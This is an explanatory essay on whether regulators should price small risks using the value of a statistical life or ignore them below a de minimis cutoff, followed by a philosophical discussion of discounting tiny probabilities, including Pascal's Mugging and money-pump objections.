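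The 1996 Food Quality Protection Act requires EPA to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and household products. The agency must also consider the combined effect of pesticides that do harm in the same way, such as the organophosphates, which all disrupt the same enzyme in the nervous system. EPA calls the total allowed a "risk cup". Once existing uses fill it, the agency can't approve another without reducing one of them.

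These totals still cover only one kind of hazard at a time. ICRP advises against even adding a person's doses from work, medicine and the environment for regulatory purposes, and the risk cup takes no account of air pollution. A broader New Jersey law of 2020 required officials to consider all the pollution already affecting a poor or minority neighbourhood before allowing a new incinerator or power plant there.

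Adding up a person's risks from all sources shows whether the total is too high, but not which source to reduce. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, each microsievert adds the same risk whichever source it comes from, so the cheapest reduction may come from a source that would pass a de minimis test on its own.

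## Should small risks be priced in proportion or cut off at a threshold?

Pricing works better than a cutoff when an agency has reasonable estimates of a risk and of what it would cost to reduce it. A cutoff makes sense when producing those estimates would take more effort than they are worth, though nobody has shown which cutoffs meet that condition. To price a risk, an agency puts a money value on each small reduction in people's chance of dying and compares the total with the cost. Every risk then counts, however small, and a one-in-ten-million risk counts a tenth as much as a one-in-a-million risk.

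### The value of a statistical life

If a million people would each pay $13 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is a rate for small changes in risk and doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $13 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a little more safety, which is the usual method in Europe. US agencies rely mainly on wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more. Then

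VSL = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million.

That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The uncertainty is large, since the department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, but in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) it told analysts to also try $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Agencies' main estimates are fairly close together. For 2021 the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, the Department of Health and Human Services about $12.1 million and EPA about $12.2 million.

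Researchers typically study risks of around one in 10,000, so an analyst who prices a one-in-a-million risk assumes that the same rate holds for risks 100 times smaller. Economic theory supports this, because paying a few dollars hardly affects what else a person can afford. Surveys fit the theory less well, since people often offer almost as much for a small reduction in risk as for one ten times larger. Agencies nevertheless apply the same rate to even the smallest risks. At $14.2 million per death prevented, removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth 1.4 cents to each person, or $4.7 million across 330 million Americans.

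### A city and a village

Suppose a regulator ignores any water contaminant that adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of death, and orders suppliers to remove anything above that level. The table applies this rule and a VSL of $14.2 million to two invented cases.

| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Lifetime risk to each | 0.5 in a million | 50 in a million |
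| Expected deaths | 5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of removal | $2 million | $40 million |
| Value of removal at VSL | $71 million | $1.4 million |
| Decision under the cutoff | Do nothing | Remove it |
| Decision under pricing | Remove it | Do nothing |

Under the cutoff, the village's supplier must spend $400 million per death prevented, and the regulator passes up the chance to save lives in the city for $400,000 each. Pricing avoids both mistakes but leaves the villagers with a risk 100 times that of the city's residents. If the regulator added EPA's usual ceiling on individual risk, 100 in a million, the villagers' risk would not exceed it and the city would still get clean water.

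The table leaves out the discounting that analysts apply to future benefits, which matters because cancers may appear decades after exposure. At 2% a year, a death prevented in 30 years counts for 55% of one prevented today, and at 7% it counts for 13%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to replace 2023 guidance based on a 2% rate with the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. The city's filter passes even at 7%, but many less favourable projects would not.

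### What agencies changed in 2026

For decades the largest benefit in US cost-benefit analyses came from reducing fine particles, air pollution that contributes to heart and lung disease. When EPA tightened the national limit on them in 2024, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, it expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits.

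In January 2026, in a routine rule on gas turbines, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Arnold & Porter, a law firm, 2026). In the economic analysis for that rule, EPA (2026) says its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It objects especially to using one national average for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution, since the benefit depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. EPA will still estimate the tons removed, and says it will resume pricing the health benefits when it is "confident enough in the modeling".

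Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA had reported ranges and uncertainties for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. Hubbell used to lead the EPA group that made these estimates. They point out that costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still gives them in dollars. In the turbine analysis, EPA puts the net saving to industry at $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate.

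EPA's complaint about national averages is fair, but it is a reason to use better models or wider ranges. If the evidence puts a benefit between $10 billion and $50 billion, leaving it out of the total is less accurate than using any figure in that range. EPA said in a statement in The Republic, a newspaper, that "not monetizing" a health effect does not mean ignoring it. Officials can weigh deaths without pricing them, but anyone who compares only the dollar figures will count those deaths as zero. The omission can reverse the result of the comparison. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants will cause health losses worth more than double the savings EPA expects.

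EPA is also considering whether to treat health benefits differently where the air already meets the national limit. If it left those benefits out, the limit would become a cutoff. Hubbell and Krupnick say the evidence supports a straight-line relationship between concentration and harm, with no threshold, and some studies have found that each microgram does more harm at low concentrations. The cutoff would also move whenever EPA changed the limit. In November 2025 the agency argued in court that the 2024 limit was unlawful. If the limit went back to 12 and EPA counted only benefits above it, the calculation would leave out most of the 4,500 deaths.

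The Consumer Product Safety Commission made a smaller change in February 2026, when it withdrew its 2024 guidance valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million (PolicyRisk, *CPSC returns to single VSL for all ages*). A safer cot design that costs $20 million per death prevented would have passed a cost-benefit test under that guidance but would now fail.

### Adler's argument

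In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler finds no moral theory under which a perfectly rational and conscientious official clearly should use a cutoff. An official who maximises expected welfare weights each outcome by its probability, so the weight shrinks smoothly and never drops suddenly to zero. The same is true if the official cares only about health. A cutoff may nearly always give the right answer, but an official who could do the full calculation instantly and at no cost would have no reason to accept even occasional mistakes.

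Cutoffs look more promising to people who believe in rights that officials may not override for the general good, because perhaps exposing someone to a risk violates their rights only if the risk is serious. Adler offers a counterexample in which someone plays Russian roulette with you, for thrills, using a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills you, that person has surely wronged you, even though the risk was a tenth of the usual one-in-a-million cutoff.

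A defender of the cutoff could apply it only to people who don't intend to impose a risk, such as drivers, because driving has benefits. Adler replies that the benefits should then decide the matter directly. A chemical might be harmless except to people with a very rare mutation, whom it kills early. One version also makes those people much healthier while they live, and the other does nothing for them. A cutoff excuses a polluter who releases either version, since hardly anyone has the mutation, but Adler thinks it is wrong to release the version that doesn't benefit them.

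Adler proposes instead allowing a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the value of the expected deaths by some multiple. He describes a polluting process that saves $70 million a year compared with a cleaner one, but causes ten more expected deaths and exposes some people to a risk of one in 10,000. He values each life at $6 million.

| | Yearly savings | Expected deaths | Value of deaths | Savings ÷ value of deaths |
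|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | $70 million | 10 | $60 million | 1.2 |
| Risks 100 times smaller | $70 million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | 117 |
| Risks and savings 100 times smaller | $0.7 million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | 1.2 |

If the required multiple is ten, only the process in the middle row is acceptable. The process in the last row fails, even though nobody's risk exceeds one in a million, because its benefit is too small relative to the deaths it causes. The British ALARP test uses a similar multiple but applies it to the cost of a safety measure.

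Adler also considers the view that moral rules are those people would accept in a fair agreement. In John Rawls's version, people judge each option by its worst possible result, however unlikely, so they would pay the most attention to the unlikely harms that a cutoff excludes. Adler leaves open whether some other versions could support a cutoff.

The polluter example is a better test than the bomb example, since regulators mostly deal with the side effects of useful activities. But it assumes that somebody has already calculated the savings and the expected deaths, and the practical argument for cutoffs applies when nobody has.

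### Limited time

No official can consider every possible outcome, and Adler accepts that this probably justifies some cutoffs. A quick screening test saves effort if it resolves enough cases without a full analysis. The FDA takes about 3.4 hours to screen a packaging chemical and about 300 hours to review one fully, so screening saves time as long as it resolves more than about one case in 90. The saving disappears if the agency must do a full risk assessment to prove that a risk is trivial, as the court noted in the case of the two dyes.

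Saving time does not by itself justify a cutoff, since tossing a coin would save even more. A cutoff of one in ten would be quick to apply but would ignore terrible risks. Adler argues that decision theory has no good method for telling a sensible shortcut from a reckless one. To find out whether a shortcut is worthwhile in a particular case, an official would have to work out what the full analysis would conclude, which would take the effort the shortcut was meant to save.

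This objection is weaker against a cutoff that an agency applies thousands of times, because the agency could fully analyse 50 of the cases it had screened out and see how many deaths it could have prevented and at what cost. Rulis did something similar in advance when he estimated how often an untested packaging chemical would exceed a one-in-a-million risk. An agency can discover that a cutoff is bad without a perfect standard to compare it with, even though, as Adler would point out, the "full" analysis also simplifies the world and needs its own justification.

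### Predictability and manipulation

Whipple adds in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that a cutoff gives companies a target. A manufacturer that knows the threshold can design a product to stay below it, without guessing how an official will weigh costs and benefits. Whipple also warns that a formal cutoff might seem to legitimise risks that agencies now tolerate only because they lack time to deal with them. He suggests describing such risks as too low a priority to regulate, rather than as acceptable. An agency that took this advice would have a reason to return to those risks when it had more staff or a cheaper remedy.

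Another defence of cutoffs is that a simple rule may restrain officials better than a cost-benefit analysis, which they can distort to please an industry or to pursue their own idea of the public good. Adler doubts that cutoffs are simple enough. A court can easily check whether a car was doing 55 miles per hour, but it has to rely on a contested risk assessment to check whether a chemical's risk exceeds one in a million. Checking is even harder if the cutoff is a phrase like "reasonably certain".

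Adler is right that officials can manipulate a risk assessment, but a cost-benefit analysis usually includes a risk assessment too. It also requires a VSL, a discount rate, a cost estimate and a decision about which benefits to include. EPA's change in 2026 shows how much that last decision can matter. But a cutoff makes a small manipulation more rewarding. Lowering an estimate from 1.1 in a million to 0.9 could exempt a chemical, whereas under pricing it would reduce the estimated benefit of regulation by about 18%.

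### Discernible risk

In a 1991 article, Frank Cross, Daniel Byrd and Lester Lave proposed "discernible risk" as the standard for deciding which carcinogens pose a significant risk. Under this standard, agencies would not regulate an effect too small to distinguish statistically from the ordinary rate of cancer. The standard is appealing because regulators would rely on observable harm rather than on extrapolation far below the data.

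Adler objects that proof of who caused a death matters to a court awarding damages afterwards, but a regulator is trying to prevent the death. He also points out that discernibility doesn't correspond to any level of risk. An unlikely death may leave clear evidence of its cause, while if two companies each expose a person to a one-in-ten risk of cancer and the person develops it, it may be impossible to tell which company was responsible.

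A standard that regulated only discernible risks could also miss large harms. Because cancer is so common, researchers who compared a million exposed people with a million unexposed ones could reliably detect only an increase of roughly 1,100 in a million or more. To detect an increase of one in a million, they would need over a trillion people in each group. A chemical that added 1,000 in a million to everyone's lifetime risk could therefore escape regulation while killing about 330,000 of the Americans now alive. Researchers could detect a far smaller increase in a very rare cancer, such as the liver cancer that vinyl chloride causes. The standard would thus be stricter about rare cancers than common ones, although a death from either is equally bad. Discernibility is useful for deciding how much to trust an estimate, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a substance does.

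### Pricing a global catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley use VSL to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, or roughly one in 1,000 a year. This is ten times the most HSE would tolerate for a member of the public, so a limit on individual risk would also require action.

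Their proposed programme includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, which amounts to 181,500 expected deaths prevented. They use a low VSL of $7 million, and assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and that the government discounts it at 7% a year:

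181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

The programme passes even on these cautious assumptions. At the current VSL of $14.2 million, the benefit would be about $1.3 trillion.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they support with a judgement and no data. They claim that, across a huge number of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. On the cautious figures, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the estimated risk. But if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk to break even, which is much harder to believe.

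The case for preventing pandemics depends less on such guesses. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, so that reduction would cut the risk by about a fifth. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cut it by more than that, for less than $32 billion a year.

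Whether VSL can be extended to the death of most of humanity is open to dispute. The change in each person's risk, 0.055 points over a decade, is about one in 18,000 a year, which is not far from the risks in wage studies, but in a catastrophe everyone would die together. Multiplying $14.2 million by the US population gives $4.7 quadrillion, about 150 times what the country produces in a year. Americans could not pay that to avoid certain death, so an analyst cannot use VSL to price the catastrophe itself. An analyst can still use it to price a small cut in the risk, because Americans could afford the roughly $7,800 each that the formula assigns to a 0.055-point reduction.

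Analysts also disagree about how much to value each life. When Posner priced the end of the world in his collider example, he used $50,000 per life, nearly 300 times less than the Department of Transportation's figure. Some difference is reasonable, because he was counting everyone on Earth and most people are much poorer than Americans. But there is also a strong reason to use a value higher than the ordinary VSL. Workers who take dangerous jobs for extra pay expect their children to survive and their country to carry on, so their extra pay doesn't reflect the loss of either.

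Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their main calculation. If the government treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming harm, it could justify extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule reduction in extinction risk, and voters would reject that. Shulman and Thornley would instead measure people's concern for the future by what they are willing to pay. If Americans would give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could start to rebuild civilisation.

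Under this approach, the government never spends more on reducing a risk than people think the reduction is worth, so it needs no probability cutoff to avoid ruinous spending on remote dangers. The drawback is that people not yet born count only as much as present voters care about them.

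## Does regulatory practice support ignoring tiny probabilities in rational choice?

Regulatory practice only weakly supports the view that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities. When agencies disregard a small risk, the possible harm is usually limited, and when the harm could be very large, they often require a lower probability before disregarding it. Philosophers who defend the view, however, are mainly concerned with tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses.

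### The case for ignoring them

Philosophers call the view probability discounting. In its simplest version, a person chooses a threshold t, drops every outcome less probable than t, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If P(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) is its value, then

value of an option = [sum of P(o) × u(o)] ÷ [sum of P(o)],

where both sums cover only the outcomes with a probability of at least t. If t is zero, this is ordinary expected value.

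The purpose of ignoring tiny probabilities is to avoid fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defines this as the view that a chance of a good enough outcome always beats a sure thing, however small the chance and however good the sure thing. Anyone who maximises expected value has to accept this if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Kosonen (2022) gives the example of "Pascal's Mugging" in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. A stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. If there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 expected happy days. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days.

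Charities face a less fanciful version. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, supposes that a trillion trillion people may live in the future and that giving $4,000 to a good charity saves one life today. Spending the $4,000 on reducing the risk of human extinction would then have a higher expected value, even if it lowered the risk by only slightly more than one in a trillion trillion.

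In the early 18th century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities to solve a puzzle about a coin game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

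In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he reasoned that a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within the next 24 hours, which mortality tables put at about one in 10,190. With that threshold, only the first 13 flips of the St. Petersburg coin game count, so the game is worth about $13. Condorcet later used similar reasoning to reach a threshold of one in 144,768.

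In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities" at stake. His own threshold is one in two quadrillion, which makes the coin game worth $50, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different thresholds.

Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends the weaker claim that a rational person may ignore probabilities below some threshold but doesn't have to. The threshold can differ from one decision to another. He argues that no practical rule can require infinite precision, so the rule everyone accepts, that outcomes with a probability of zero don't matter, must allow some tolerance around zero.

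The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that merely permitting people to ignore small probabilities doesn't solve the original puzzle, because someone who declines to ignore them could still rationally pay a fortune for the coin game. The idea of tolerance also has a problem, because how much imprecision matters usually depends on the consequences of being wrong. A gap that is harmless in a garden gate may be fatal in a jet engine. If the tolerance shrinks as the stakes grow, the mugger can make a tiny probability matter again by raising the stakes.

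The standard axioms of rational choice imply that value has an upper limit, which avoids fanaticism and defeats the mugger's argument without discounting tiny probabilities. Kosonen objects that, with such a limit, saving some very large number of lives for certain is better than almost certainly saving any larger number, however large.

### The argument from practice

Buffon observed which risks people like him ignored and inferred that a reasonable person may ignore them too. This works only if people's everyday reactions to risk are rational, which he didn't show. A modern defender of ignoring tiny probabilities can appeal to regulators as better judges of risk. The FDA, the EPA and nuclear regulators employ experts, publish their reasons and answer critics, and they all disregard some small risks. If careful institutions do this when other people's lives are at stake, it seems odd to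 call it irrational.

But regulatory practice supports Monton only if institutions ignore small probabilities whatever the stakes, and many familiar cutoffs don't work that way. Suppose a packaging chemical gives 1,000 people each a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected toll is 0.001 deaths, valued at about $14,000 using the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. A full FDA review would probably cost more, so an official who maximised expected value would also allow the chemical without one.

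Other thresholds are for accepting risks rather than ignoring them, a distinction Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) draw in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it has still taken that risk into account. EPA's ceiling of one in 10,000 and the British category of tolerable risk both concern acceptance, so neither is evidence for probability discounting.

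Institutions often guard against less likely failures when the damage would be greater, which is the reverse of what Monton recommends. British dams above towns must withstand much rarer floods than most American levees, and the US guidelines for launching plutonium require larger radiation doses to be less likely. In the Kalkar case, the German Constitutional Court said that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the chance of an accident must be.

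The best evidence for the argument comes from rules that ignore severity. At Yucca Mountain, analysts must leave out any event with a yearly chance below one in 100 million, however much damage it would do. A bank's value at risk is the same whether the losses beyond it are slightly larger or ruinous. Experts designed both rules with care, and both have had legal force.

Even these rules give Monton's argument only limited support. The EPA chose the Yucca Mountain cutoff for a single nuclear waste repository in a desert, where the worst accident would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Value at risk suits shareholders better than the public, and after the 2008 crisis bank supervisors replaced it, for trading losses, with a measure that includes the size of extreme losses.

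The Yucca Mountain cutoff is also 20 million times Monton's, so by his standard the analysts leave out many events they ought to count. An agency that adopted his threshold would rarely have a reason to use it.

However, Fukushima and the 2008 crisis don't refute probability discounting, because the probabilities involved were never tiny. The forecast that TEPCO set aside implied a large tsunami about once in 500 years, and 28% of the AAA-rated securities defaulted. People had underestimated these probabilities or refused to believe them.

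Practice can also support taking tiny probabilities into account. Kokotajlo (2018) observes that people fasten their seatbelts, vote and build safer nuclear reactors, although each has only a small chance of making a difference. He finds it hard to construct a theory that rejects efforts to protect the distant future without also rejecting these ordinary precautions.

Officials have come closest to facing Pascal's Mugging in the disputes over particle colliders. The leader of CERN's safety panel refused to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population, a position close to Monton's, but the panel was assessing its own laboratory's machine. The German Constitutional Court, which had no such stake, dismissed the complaint because the complainant had no coherent account of the danger. It did not rely on the principle that a small enough chance of destroying the Earth can be ignored.

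### Splitting a risk until it disappears

A cutoff for individual outcomes gives different answers depending on how finely someone describes them. Buffon's own example shows the problem. His 56-year-old has a chance of about one in 10,190 of dying on any given day, which is just below the threshold. Suppose an insurer offers him a policy that costs $2,000 and pays his family $100,000 if he dies within a year. His chance of dying in that time is

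1 − (1 − 1/10,190)^365 ≈ 3.5%.

The expected payment is about $3,500, so the policy is worth buying. If he treats "I die this year" as a single outcome, probability discounting gives the same answer, because 3.5% is far above one in 10,000. But if he lists 365 outcomes, from "I die on 1 January" to "I die on 31 December", each is below the threshold. He therefore ignores them all and concludes that the policy is worthless, although neither his health nor the policy has changed.

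In other cases, every outcome falls below the threshold. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can end up in about 8 × 10^67 equally likely orders, each with a probability far below anyone's threshold. A person who ignores them all has nothing left to evaluate, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Kosonen considers grouping outcomes that are equally good or bad. This helps in the insurance case, since the family receives $100,000 whichever day he dies. But if the policy paid one dollar more for each day he survived, the 365 outcomes would all have different values, and each would again be ignored as too improbable. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says that the chance of a pandemic wiping out humanity in any particular hour, such as between one and two o'clock on a given afternoon in 2055, is tiny, but that it would be "mad" to ignore the total risk for that reason.

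A better version, which she calls tail discounting, ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the two extreme ends. With Buffon's threshold, this would remove about one in 10,000 from the man's 3.5% chance of dying and leave the rest. Value at risk works similarly, so a bank can't reduce it by describing its losses more finely. But finer descriptions can get around the Yucca Mountain cutoff, as in the insurance example.

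### One town or the whole country?

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no single threshold can suit every situation. If 10^20 people each faced a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, about 100 million would die, even though the risk to each person seems negligible. The threshold must therefore depend on the context, including how many people are at risk.

They then pose a dilemma about how wide that context should be. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-ten-million risk of death, and 1,000 towns of 10,000 people must each decide whether to allow it. Each town expects 0.001 deaths and may reasonably call that negligible. If they all allow the chemical, the expected toll is one death, which nobody would call negligible. To avoid this result, an official would have to apply the threshold to the whole population, including people not yet born, and account for all the other chemicals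 they will encounter. No official can do that, and trying would use up the effort a cutoff was meant to save. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a de minimis threshold is wrong as a principle and probably useless as a shortcut.

The first conclusion is convincing, but the second goes too far. A regulator can allow roughly for other sources without knowing the whole future, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with its exemption level for radiation. The FDA's packaging threshold also does save hundreds of hours per case.

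Kosonen describes a similar conflict between each person's view and the group's. Someone in a crowded area fires a gun into the air to celebrate, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems to make everyone better off, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

### Dominated choices and money pumps

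Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that probability discounting treats two options as equal when one is plainly better. For example, a risk analyst might be comparing two playground paints solely on health grounds, where the only difference is that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, the analyst must rank the paints equally. But the safe paint "dominates" the other, as decision theorists say, because it is at least as good whatever happens and better if such a child uses the playground.

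An obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes as a tie-breaker, which would favour the safe paint. Kosonen notes that this version still violates dominance in more complicated cases. The tie-breaker also makes very little practical difference. If the analyst also considered price, and the safe paint cost a penny more, there would be no tie and the rule would favour the dangerous paint.

Tail discounting avoids these violations of dominance, but Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who discount small probabilities violate an axiom called Independence. According to this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a 1% chance of A to a 1% chance of B, as long as the other 99% is the same in both cases. A person who violates it may be open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads to a needless loss.

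Here is a simple case. Anna ignores chances below one in 10,000 and otherwise maximises her expected winnings. She holds a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. If she wins, a dealer will offer to exchange the $1,000 for a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion. Anna knows she would accept, because that chance is above her threshold and worth $1 million to her. Before the draw, however, her chance of reaching the billion is

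1% × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 100,000,

which she ignores. From today's point of view, the exchange would turn a ticket worth $10 into one worth nothing. She therefore pays the dealer $5 to cancel the offer. She could have kept the same ticket for free by simply refusing the exchange later.

Anna could avoid the loss by deciding now to refuse the offer and keeping to that decision, but if she won, she would have to turn down something she then considered excellent. Kosonen examines several such ways to avoid the loss and concludes that the money pump makes probability discounting less plausible. Few regulators will meet a dealer like this, but the example matters because Anna values the same billion-dollar prize differently depending on whether an earlier, unrelated draw has happened.

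A series of trades raises a different difficulty. Suppose someone is certain to win a prize and can repeatedly exchange it for one 1,000 times better, each time reducing the chance of winning by 1% of its current level. The chance falls below one in a million on the 1,375th trade. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million therefore accepts 1,374 trades and refuses the next, although it is as good a bargain as the others. By then the person is already almost certain to get nothing. Kosonen argues more generally that no threshold rules out all the fanatical choices and only those.

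*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests reducing the weight of small probabilities gradually, so that it reaches zero at the threshold without a jump. But a prize with a probability just above the threshold still beats any prize with a probability below it, however much more the less likely prize is worth.

### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

The philosopher Martin Smith defends a theory that lets people ignore possible outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal (*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*). An outcome is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would need a special explanation. Smith thinks probability is the wrong way to pick out which outcomes to ignore, but his theory still uses it to weigh the rest in the usual way.

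Most people would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend without a thought. They would refuse to enter a stranger in a lottery that kills whoever gets the one marked ticket, even if there were so many tickets that the lottery was less likely to kill the stranger than the drive was to kill someone. A fatal crash would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, whereas the stranger could get the marked ticket as easily as any other. On Smith's theory, the driver may therefore ignore the risk of a crash, but nobody may ignore the risk of the marked ticket, however many tickets there are.

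The theory also solves the splitting problem. If either of two things could cause a harm, the harm is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Dividing the harm into narrower possibilities therefore can't make every one of them abnormal enough to ignore.

The same feature causes trouble when many separate faults could each lead to disaster. Suppose 20 props hold up the roof of a damaged building, and the roof will fall if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each prop, so any failure would be abnormal, and the collapse of the roof would be no less abnormal than the failure of a single prop. But if each prop has a 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of falling, and Smith's theory could allow someone to move in without considering that risk. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures raises the same problem, which is why aviation authorities set a target for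 the combined probability of these failures.

Martin Smith has answered three objections to the theory that Lundgren and Stefánsson published in 2023. The first is that the theory violates dominance, as in the playground paint case. Smith replies that if people may ignore a possibility, they may also treat two options as equal when only that possibility separates them. For those who dislike this answer, he suggests breaking ties by expected value. This is the same repair as before, and it also fails if the options differ in price by a penny.

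The second objection is that many abnormal conditions are cheap to treat. It would be wrong to ignore Addison's disease, for example, just because it is abnormal, when cortisone can treat it cheaply. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has the symptoms, not having the disease may need more explanation than having it. But a traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite can reasonably book a holiday without considering Lyme disease. This is a good answer for an individual patient, but it is less helpful to a health service deciding whether to screen a million people without symptoms, some of whom will certainly be ill.

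Their last objection is that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal, such as extreme levels of the radioactive gas radon in a building. Smith replies that low average levels don't make a high reading abnormal, though a thorough test that found nothing would make it so. He accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore terrible outcomes and thinks this is correct. Suppose you are choosing between two shops, and the route to the nearer one passes some embassies. On that route, you are slightly more likely to hit the car of an envoy whose negotiations would have prevented a nuclear war. In an expected-value calculation, this possibility may outweigh distance and prices.

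Choosing a shop on that basis does seem absurd, but an ordinary shopper doesn't know how large the difference in risk is, or whether the longer drive creates an equally remote danger. The example may show only that people shouldn't act on probabilities they have made up.

Some experts do think in terms of abnormality. Risk assessors in the oil industry plan for the worst "credible" accident and leave out meteor strikes. But abnormality fits flood protection badly. Every year has a highest flood, and a 200-year flood may need no more special explanation than an unlucky draw in a lottery. If so, levee designers would not be permitted to ignore it under Smith's theory, even though their cutoff is among the more sensible ones.

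### Applying the threshold to the total

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to rescue probability discounting by adding risks together before deciding what to ignore. It takes the risk of death from driving 500 miles as about one in a million, which makes the risk for one mile about one in 500 million. A driver who considered each mile separately might never fasten the seatbelt. The essay proposes that the driver should instead choose a policy for a lifetime of driving, and puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about one in 100. (The figures don't fit together, since at the first rate it would take five million miles to reach one in 100. But even 500,000 miles would carry a risk of one in 1,000.)

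This is a sensible way for one person to think about repeated risks. EPA's "risk cup" for pesticides and COSPAR's early limits on contaminating other planets work similarly. Under the proposal, Buffon's man also could not have divided his year into days.

It is difficult to decide which outcomes to combine before applying the threshold. The essay proposes combining only outcomes of similar value, because otherwise a negligible chance of a vast prize could pass the threshold when added to the chance of a modest one. It acknowledges that this fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each 100 times larger than the last, if the threshold is one in a million. No two prizes are similar enough to combine, so all of them are ignored. If people instead combined all outcomes before applying the threshold, they would be calculating expected value and would never ignore anything.

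It is also unclear whose actions to include. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If 100,000 operators each have an independent one-in-20,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. But if each operator applies Buffon's threshold to their own chance, none of them fires, because firing has a small cost, and the asteroid hits. The operators can avoid this by considering what they could achieve together. Whether one of them should fire then depends on how many others exist, even if the others are far away and unaffected by what that operator does. Under the threshold, a lone operator with the same one-in-20,000 chance should still do nothing.

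A commenter on the essay distinguishes a person's own choices from other people's. Someone who skips the seatbelt today can use the same excuse tomorrow, so today's decision affects a lifetime of driving, whereas one person has little influence over what the rest of humanity does. This reasoning supports wearing a seatbelt, but if everyone followed it, no one would stop the asteroid. A regulator's rules bind thousands of companies at once, so it has less excuse than a driver or an operator for looking at one source of risk at a time.

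### What practice can show

Regulatory practice is good evidence about how people with limited time should handle large numbers of small risks. Agencies have used cutoffs for decades, and some, such as the FDA's for packaging, save much work with few apparent drawbacks. This doesn't show that a person with unlimited time should use cutoffs, and Adler argues that such a person would have no need to. Legal duties, lobbying and habit also shape what agencies do, so a practice may be common for reasons that have little to do with rationality.

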